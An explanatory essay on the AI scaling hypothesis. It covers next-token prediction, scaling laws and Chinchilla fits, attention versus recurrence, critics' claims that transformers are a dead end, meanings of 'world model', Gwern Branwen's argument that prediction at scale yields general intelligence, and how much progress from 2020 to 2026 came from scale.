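# The scaling hypothesis, the case that transformers are a dead end, and the argument from shared world models

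## Transformers, scaling and the three claims in dispute

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that a general sequence model, given enough data and computation, becomes generally intelligent without a new design. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next piece of a text. Most of the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are transformers, a type of sequence model that a team working mainly at Google introduced in 2017. Critics hold that the transformer, or the way companies train it, will fall short of human-level intelligence and must be replaced. A third position is that all capable learners end up with the same internal model of the world, so the choice of design matters little.

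### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each entry in the vocabulary coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. Training uses a huge collection of text to change the parameters step by step, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

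The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It is measured in bits per token. If a model gives three successive correct tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the values are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and report the loss in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so a loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of $2^2 = 4$, the uncertainty of a fair choice among four options. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an item of probability $p$, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing what comes out of training a compressor.

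Loss per token is not comparable between companies that split text into tokens differently. The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and each smaller token is easier to predict. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes (roughly, letters) removes this distortion.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes, and a simple rule approximates it:

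$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that training run, the rule gives $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12})$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

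All of this describes pretraining, the first stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies use this stage to teach models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Jared Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A curve of falling loss therefore shows only part of a model's progress. Current models also use a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and then reads before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a model can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

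### Attention and recurrence

A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) write the operation as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Attention can link a pronoun directly to a name thousands of tokens back. During training, no position has to wait for another, so the hardware can process a whole text at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square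 of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 50 million for 10,000. The rule $C \approx 6ND$ leaves out the compute for these comparisons, which is safe only while the text is much shorter than about twelve times the network's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it).

A recurrent network reads the sequence one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step it combines the old memory with the new token to produce an updated memory, and it has no other access to earlier tokens. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text already is, so doubling the text doubles the computation. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) contrasts this with attention. The saving in memory is even larger. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that, for a text of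 about 32,000 tokens, a plain attention layer must hold 512 mebibytes of keys and values, while their recurrent layer holds about one. But a memory of fixed size has to drop some information, and recurrent networks struggle to copy or look up details from far back. Older recurrent networks were also slow to train, because each step had to wait for the previous one to finish. Newer "linear" versions use a simpler update rule that allows parallel training. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers; Merrill and colleagues use three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

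For short texts, attention can take less computation than recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues put the work at $n^2 d$ for an attention layer and $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $d$ is the width of the network, so attention takes less when $n$ is smaller than $d$. That was true for the single sentences their model translated, but it isn't for a long document or a large codebase.

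### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth power law as parameters, data or computation grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. For a given number of parameters, it made little difference whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. They concluded that additional computation should go mostly into larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as much text.

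Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and reached a different recipe, in which parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. They trace part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink) for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it is. Their formula for the loss has become the standard one:

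$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss after training, and $N$ and $D$ are parameters and tokens as before. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its finite training text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these penalties shrink with scale, while the coefficients $A$ and $B$ multiply them by a constant factor.

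*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart, fitted the formula again and found that the originally published values were slightly off. Those values implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter, and their two other methods supported that ratio. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. With loss in nats, the corrected values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$, which bring the best ratio back to about 20.

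With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a model penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.08, for a loss of 1.97 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text, took roughly as much compute to train. Its penalties are 0.05 and 0.13, for a loss of 2.00 nats. Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.03 nats lower, but it scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Some of that gap may come from other differences in how the two models were trained.

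Giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take a hundred times the computation. The formula predicts that the two penalties together would fall from 0.16 to 0.07, and the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. An advocate of scaling can point out that the gain is predictable before training, while a critic can object that it requires so much more computation. The formula cannot settle this dispute, because it predicts loss and not how much a given drop in loss improves a model's abilities. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a smaller one on far more text.

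### The three claims

The strong version of the scaling claim says that once a scalable architecture exists, training ever larger models on more data is enough for general intelligence. The weak version says that scale is necessary but that several further algorithms must still be invented. Neither version follows from the scaling law alone, since someone can accept every fitted number above and still doubt that a text predictor with a loss close to the floor $E$ would be generally intelligent.

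The dead-end claim is that improving today's transformer language models cannot lead to human-level general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent defender of this claim, left Meta and is building an alternative at his startup AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

The convergence claim is that different capable models come to represent the world in the same way, where a representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. The argument for scaling based on this claim is roughly that texts, photographs and sensor readings all come from one world, so a system that predicts them well must capture the structure that produced them. Since there is only one such structure, systems that predict well must develop similar representations. A transformer, a recurrent network and a design not yet invented would then all learn the same representation,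 and differ only in the data and computation they need to learn it. Transformers already exist and keep improving, so on this argument the sensible course is to keep enlarging them.

The argument's most disputable assumption is that transformers are among the systems that reach the shared representation, because critics deny this. Two designs could also converge in theory but differ greatly in cost. If one needs a thousand times as much computation as the other to reach the same representation, only the more efficient design may ever be affordable.

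### Five meanings of "dead end"

People who call the transformer a dead end can mean at least five different things.

- Improvement stops. Further scale brings little or no gain, in loss or in ability.
- Some computations are out of reach. However large it is, a transformer of fixed depth cannot reliably carry out certain tasks in a single pass. The standard example is state tracking, keeping an exact record of something that changes with each step, such as the position of a ball under three cups as someone shuffles them.
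- A rival improves faster. Transformers go on getting better, but another architecture gets more out of the same computation.
- The training task is wrong. Predicting the next token does not teach what general intelligence requires, whichever network does the predicting. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of missing data instead of the data itself.
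- The system cannot go on learning. Training ends, the parameters stay as they are, and whatever the model works out in one conversation leaves no trace in them.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the first of these. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This is one company's record on its own code, and the trend alone does not show how much of the gain came from scale, but the improvement has sped up rather than levelled off.

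The claim that a rival improves faster is a separate one, because it compares two architectures. The usual measure is the compute multiplier, which *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines as the computation one architecture needs to reach a given loss divided by the computation another needs. A multiplier of 1.25 means that the standard transformer needs a quarter more computation than the rival. If the rival has only a better coefficient, its advantage stays about the same as budgets grow, and a company with enough money can pay the difference. If it has a better exponent, its advantage grows with scale, and staying with the transformer becomes steadily more expensive.

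The five objections also have different remedies. Recurrent layers may cure a weakness at state tracking, but they don't address the objection that next-token prediction is the wrong task, because a recurrent language model trains on the same task. A chain of thought may also help with state tracking, since the model can write the ball's current position into the text and read it back. A model with frozen parameters could be excellent at everything it met in training and still fail to learn a new job over several months as an employee does. Critics of the transformer differ in which of the five objections they raise, so a reply to one critic often doesn't address another's objection.

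### Three meanings of "world model"

Both sides also rely on the term "world model", which Zhu (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. At least three narrower uses fit within this definition, and a game of chess shows how they differ.

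In the weakest sense of the term, a network has a world model if its internal activity encodes the current state of what it models, such as where each piece stands on a game board. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a given fact from that activity.

A dynamics model also covers how states change, such as which position results if the bishop takes the knight. For an agent that sees only part of its environment, Zhu writes this model as $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next observation given the history so far and the action taken. Including the action $a_t$ makes the model useful for planning, because an agent can compare the predicted results of several moves before it makes one. A world model in the full sense includes both the states and how they change.

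In the third use, a world model is a separate product, often a system that generates video of what happens next. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes such models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models. A video generator does not necessarily contain a dynamics model that an agent could plan with. Zhu explains that if it was trained on recordings without data on which actions produced them, it averages over whatever people happened to do. It could plausibly continue a film of a chess game without being able to help an agent choose a move.

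A language model can have a world model in either of the first two senses without being one in the third. So a researcher who finds a map of the board inside a transformer and a critic who says language models lack a world model may both be right. The map shows that the network encodes the position, but the critic may be asking for a system that can work out what a move would do. Training text does contain many actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that learning to predict the next token in it may implicitly teach a model some dynamics.

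## The argument that prediction at scale produces general intelligence

Falling loss does not explain why a system trained only to predict text should learn to reason. The best-known explanation is in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen published it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The essay builds on older arguments by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

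1. Human-level intelligence takes enormous computing power, and researchers find the right algorithms once they have that power.
2. As computation gets cheaper, general methods that can absorb more of it overtake methods built on human expertise.
3. Predicting text is a general method of this kind. People's writing depends on logic, causes and motives, so ideal prediction requires a grasp of all of these.
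4. A model learns common, shallow patterns first, so the error that remains depends more and more on understanding.
5. If the data are varied enough, a large network reduces that error more cheaply by learning general rules than by memorising cases.
6. Loss keeps falling as models, data and computation grow.
7. A large enough predictor therefore becomes generally intelligent without a new design.

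### Computing power and general methods

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the brain with the PDP-10, a computer then common in AI laboratories. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, on a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, making it 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, also gave a gap of roughly a million times. Moravec compared AI to early aviation, arguing that flight is very hard with a weak engine, but that with enough power almost anything flies and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. Because the price of electronics was falling, he expected a million dollars to buy the computing power of a brain in about ten years, which proved far too early. Moravec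 (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s.

An early rebuttal, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. It argues that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. It adds that, by Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, someone could already have demonstrated it at that slow speed.

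The objection is a good argument against the claim that AI lacked only speed. But the two days are the time needed to run a finished vision program, not to find one, and modern programs come from training on huge numbers of images. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen recalls dismissing Moravec's argument for years as magical thinking, because nobody can get an algorithm by buying computers. The role of trial and error changed Branwen's mind. A researcher who can do only a few runs usually sees a good idea fail and gives up, while one with more computation can keep adjusting it until it works. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites the computer scientist Peter Norvig's account of how, around 1981, he and his fellow graduate students gave a neural network its first real problem and abandoned it after about two days of computing. Branwen calculates that a single graphics processor from 2020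 could do the same work in under a millisecond.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues for general methods from the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

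This record supports general methods as a class, and Sutton names two that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. It isn't specific evidence for next-token prediction or the transformer, and Sutton later rejected language models as a route to general intelligence. The winning systems also had some assumptions built in. As Sutton notes, modern vision networks still use convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. A better architecture that also improved with computation would fit the lesson equally well.

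### What a model learns as its loss falls

Branwen describes training in bits per character, using illustrative numbers that come from watching small recurrent networks predict text one character at a time. At the start, the network assigns equal probability to all 256 possible values of a byte, so its loss is $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits per character. It soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters. This alone lowers the loss to about 5 bits, although the output is still gibberish.

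The network learns spelling and punctuation next, at 3 to 4 bits. It can complete a word from its first half, but its sentences mean nothing. Below 3 bits, it has learned which words occur together, so "Jefferson" raises the odds of "Washington" nearby. It learns word order and grammar at around 2 bits, and its sentences start to make sense, though it may still write that Washington was president after Jefferson. Between 1 and 2 bits, a few sentences at a time can pass for human writing. The remaining mistakes concern facts, causes and people. A character is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, an argument drifts off topic, or someone does something physically impossible. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits.

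Later measurements support part of this sequence. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tracked a transformer with 1.7 billion parameters during training. Its predictions from short stretches of text soon neared their final quality, while its use of distant text improved much more slowly. In well-trained models, loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, so text from several pages back helps to predict the next word. Not every long-range gain is a sign of understanding, since a model could benefit from a long context simply by becoming surer of the topic. However, Scheibner and colleagues calculate that topic alone would explain their results only if very little uncertainty remained once the topic was known.

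### Why the last gains may demand the most understanding

In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. A model that guesses between the two at random has a loss of $-\log_2(1/2) = 1$ bit on the pronoun, and a model that knows the answer has almost none. The sentence has 73 characters, so always choosing the right pronoun lowers the average loss by only $1/73$, or about 0.014 bits per character. The gain is even smaller in ordinary text, where such choices are rarer. Keeping track of whether a character is alive may reduce the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

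Average loss therefore weights a skill by how often text requires it and how many bits it saves, not by how much it matters to a reader. Spelling helps predict every word, while knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt, or following the schemes of a dozen rivals at a dinner party, helps only once in many thousands of pages. Once a model has learned the frequent patterns, it can improve only on these rare cases. Branwen compares them to decisions in a human life. Almost everyone walks downstairs and picks up a mug equally well, but one bad decision out of millions can put a person in prison, so a tiny improvement in average judgement can matter a great deal.

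By this argument, deep understanding would lower the loss only slightly, but a small drop could also come from memorising the many rare names, dates and quotations in text. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they understand. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, grants that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because reasoning only rarely helps with the next token.

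### General rules and memorised cases

To explain why a network would stop memorising, Branwen proposes that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models, each a possible solution to part of the task. Some only store examples. These are quick to learn and do well when there is little data, so training can end before better ones take over. Models that fit chance patterns in the data make different errors from one another, and these tend to cancel out when the network combines the models, which favours simple solutions.

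Addition shows how more data could lead a network to learn a general procedure instead of memorising answers. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space the procedure would need. But there are about eight billion ways to add one five-digit number to another, and a table of answers grows with every new sum while the procedure stays the same size. Past some point the procedure is the more compact way to predict the data, and the network may switch to it suddenly. If the data contain many related tasks, the same pressure for compactness favours a general ability to learn new tasks from examples, which Branwen calls meta-learning.

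*The Scaling Hypothesis* cites supporting results from CoinRun and Procgen, video games that generate new levels automatically. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. The account of competing smaller models is still a conjecture, and Branwen describes the reasons for generalisation as heavily debated.

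Branwen accepts that a network can do no better than memorise when a problem has too few examples. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim about the last gains, because the errors that remain late in training are on rare cases. Both can be true only if many rare cases share a rule. Tracking who is alive plausibly qualifies, since the same rule applies to every character in every story, but a skill that appears in a handful of documents and resembles nothing else would not.

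### Who held the strong and weak hypotheses in 2020

The strong hypothesis relies on a scalable architecture, such as attention or convolution, that a designer can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem. Branwen expects more sophisticated behaviour to emerge as such networks grow, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He attributes this view to OpenAI, particularly Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who were both then at the company. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind and could not win by DeepMind's methods, so it bet on simple algorithms and large networks, and hoped that each success would fund the next increase in scale.

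DeepMind, and especially its co-founder Demis Hassabis, held what Branwen called the weak hypothesis. On this view, a mammal's brain solves a set of separate problems, such as exploration, long-term memory and modelling the world, and researchers must invent and tune an algorithm for each. Computation helps them search for those algorithms and enlarge each component, which improves it. Because no sharp line separates humans from rats, a complete rat-level system would mainly need more scale to reach human level. Branwen expected this programme to take another decade or two.

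This was an outsider's reading of the two companies, and Branwen was unsure where Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, stood.

### From perfect prediction to feasible training

Branwen calls the case for prediction "logically impeccable" but says it never seemed convincing. The argument is that a model able to answer every possible trick question hidden in text would have to understand what it was reading. This applies to a perfect predictor, and it doesn't establish whether any affordable training run comes close to one.

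Computer science has other perfect solutions that nobody can use. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that shorter explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its method of prediction will in time learn any pattern that a program can generate. No computer can run AIXI, because the programs are infinite in number and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever finish. Branwen asks why text prediction should not be one more such scheme, and lists ways it could fail:

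- Subtle skills such as logical reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that learning them would take more text than exists.
- Loss might fall so slowly that models would have to be impossibly large.
- Abstraction might need a different architecture, so that existing models would level off at a poor standard.
- A model might go on absorbing facts and surface patterns and never reach anything deeper.

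Branwen replied by pointing to GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but a similar design and the same simple training task. Branwen had suspected that the returns to scale would be fading by 100 billion parameters, but loss kept falling along the predicted curve. More surprisingly, GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, although nobody had designed it to do so. It did arithmetic, translated text and unscrambled anagrams this way. In the 2024 interview Branwen calls GPT-3 "the crucial test", because the model should have been unimpressive if the scaling hypothesis were false. Branwen thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the main advantage of transformers was efficiency.

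The result is strong evidence against the worry that useful abilities would require an impossibly large scale, but it is much weaker evidence about abstraction or general intelligence, which GPT-3 did not have. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also overstates how far the loss had fallen. It reports that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits per token and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-3's loss was about 2.5 in bits, so the drop was closer to a quarter. The new abilities are more impressive given the smaller drop, but the correction undermines any forecast that relies on the halving.

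### Prediction at human level

Branwen guessed that GPT-3's prediction error was still about twice a human's. He extended the scaling curve, in what he called an irresponsible extrapolation, and estimated that matching humans would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's training computation. He had to guess at human error because few studies had tested people on the same task as a model.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at predicting web text. Sixty people guessed each next token in random passages and were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who made more than 500 guesses did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was the real continuation and how confident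 they were. Shlegeris and colleagues used these answers to estimate human perplexity, which was again worse than that of small models. Tokens are unfamiliar units for people, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. People are also poor at stating exact probabilities, which probably inflated the perplexity estimate.

The older human figures come from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 had people guess successive letters and estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues find that models with one to eight billion parameters fall within this range when given 100 characters of context, and improve with more. On either comparison, models far short of general intelligence already predict text about as well as people do, or better.

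Reaching human-level average loss does not show that a model has human-level understanding. Suppose a model beats a person by 0.1 bits on 99% of tokens, because it knows more names and stock phrases, but loses by 5 bits on the 1% that need reasoning. Its average loss is still lower, by $0.99 \times 0.1 - 0.01 \times 5 = 0.049$ bits per token. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that a model's lead may come from its greater store of general knowledge, and that it could still be poor at planning.

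Branwen's essay also sets a stricter condition, that a model must predict as well as a person on every string of text, including those that test reasoning. The experiments do not refute this version of the argument. But the scaling law predicts average loss, and average loss does not show when a model has met this condition.

### Branwen's later reviews

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Branwen judged that the hypothesis was holding up. The scaling curves had not bent, and DeepMind and Google had begun to prioritize scale. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* also made forecasts, to which Branwen later added verdicts. Branwen was most wrong in expecting large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's success later that year pushed them to do so. Branwen also expected the largest vision models to stop falling for adversarial examples,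 inputs altered slightly to fool a network, but notes in 2025 that nobody has yet shown this. Branwen thought simpler networks without attention might catch up at scale, but they remain "distinctly inferior". Branwen correctly guessed that automated theorem proving was close to a sudden leap.

By 2024 Branwen had a broader theory, in which intelligence is a search through possible programs and more computation allows a search through more and longer ones. In this theory, a brain or network learns and recombines many specialised solutions rather than relying on a master algorithm. In the interview, Branwen calls the relationship between human and artificial intelligence the theory's biggest unresolved tension, and admits to arguing one day that language models learn efficiently from data and the next that they don't.

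Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, begun in 2024 and revised in June 2026, calls the scaling view broadly correct but lists anomalies that the view doesn't explain. People appear to learn from far less data than language models do. Tiny models predict text better than people but do much worse at real tasks, so "something is clearly missing" from the simple story about prediction. Branwen suspects that people predict the important tokens better, but doesn't know how they do it.

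The proposed remedy keeps the same network but trains it differently. Developers would train a model with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, using relatively few steps and making much larger adjustments to the parameters at each step. Branwen hopes that such a model would perform badly for most of its training, memorise little and then settle on general solutions. Tests on arithmetic and adversarial images could show whether the approach works, though Branwen rates the idea "unlikely".

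## How much of the progress from 2020 to 2026 came from scale

In 2020 GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting the score, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

Harder tests have replaced it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Models have also improved at mathematics. GPT-3 usually got the sum of two five-digit numbers wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,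 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, and the company's model Claude did much of the work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

Language models did not level off soon after GPT-3. But these newer systems all differ from GPT-3 in more than size, so their progress supports the scaling hypothesis only to the extent that scale caused it.

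### What companies scaled

Companies increased four things: the computation that goes into pretraining, the training data, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model uses while it answers.

OpenAI's figures separate the first two from the others. Pachocki puts pretraining loss on the company's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss then barely moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The models still got much better, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In the scores that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5 is at 119, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152, so most of the gain came while pretraining loss was nearly flat.

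Kaplan makes the same point with four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's variant of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four, but it scores below both o1 and o3, which are reasoning models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The step from GPT-4o to o1 gained 15.5 points and combines a new method with the computation OpenAI spent on it. The step from o1 to o3 gained 6.5 points and is closer to pure scaling, since OpenAI said when it released o3 that it had used ten times as much computation, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning when answering. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the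 same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These gains are hard to divide between reinforcement learning and the computation used to answer, because a model gains little from long answers unless it has learned to reason in them, and reinforcement learning consists largely of producing such answers.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the speedup to reasoning models. Some of this may be a one-time boost. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that reinforcement learning at first used a small share of training computation, but used almost as much as pretraining by the time of xAI's Grok 4. A company can raise that share tenfold without building anything larger, but only until it reaches the limit of its hardware.

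Pretraining then began to improve again. OpenAI's loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), treats this as settling the question of a plateau. The shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and acknowledges that it kept only a small amount of code out of training for the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

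### New ideas or more scaling

Four changes since GPT-3 are difficult to classify.

A mixture of experts replaces some layers with many parallel subnetworks and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. $N$ in the rule $C \approx 6ND$ then counts only the parameters a token passes through. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A network of the same size that used every parameter for every token would have needed about thirty times as many.

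Training with verifiable rewards is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for example by comparing a math answer with the known one or running tests on code. Long reasoning extends the model's chain of thought to thousands of tokens. Tools let the model search the web, run programs and read the output, so it no longer has to do everything inside the network.

The strong hypothesis, read strictly, is that training ever larger models on more data is enough. By that standard, at least three of these four are new ideas. Verifiable rewards change what the model is trained to do, long reasoning changes how it is used, and tools are not part of the network at all. Mixture of experts fits the hypothesis most easily, because the model is still a next-token predictor made of uniform, repeated parts. A looser reading counts all four as scaling, because each is simple and general,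 contains little human knowledge of any particular subject, and turns more computation into more ability, as Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson".

The strict reading has done worse. GPT-4.5 was a direct test of a larger predictor, and it did worse than models that combined smaller improvements in loss with reinforcement learning. A much larger predictor might eventually have overtaken these reasoning models, but no company has found one worth paying for. But this does little to support the critics' case for replacing the transformer. None of the four changes requires giving up attention, and reinforcement learning worked because pretraining had already produced a model that sometimes solved the problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough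 for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

### Dividing the gains

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

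GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A model at the $10^{26}$ limit therefore used roughly 320 times as much computation. Branwen extrapolated in 2020 that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which is about 7,000 times the limit.

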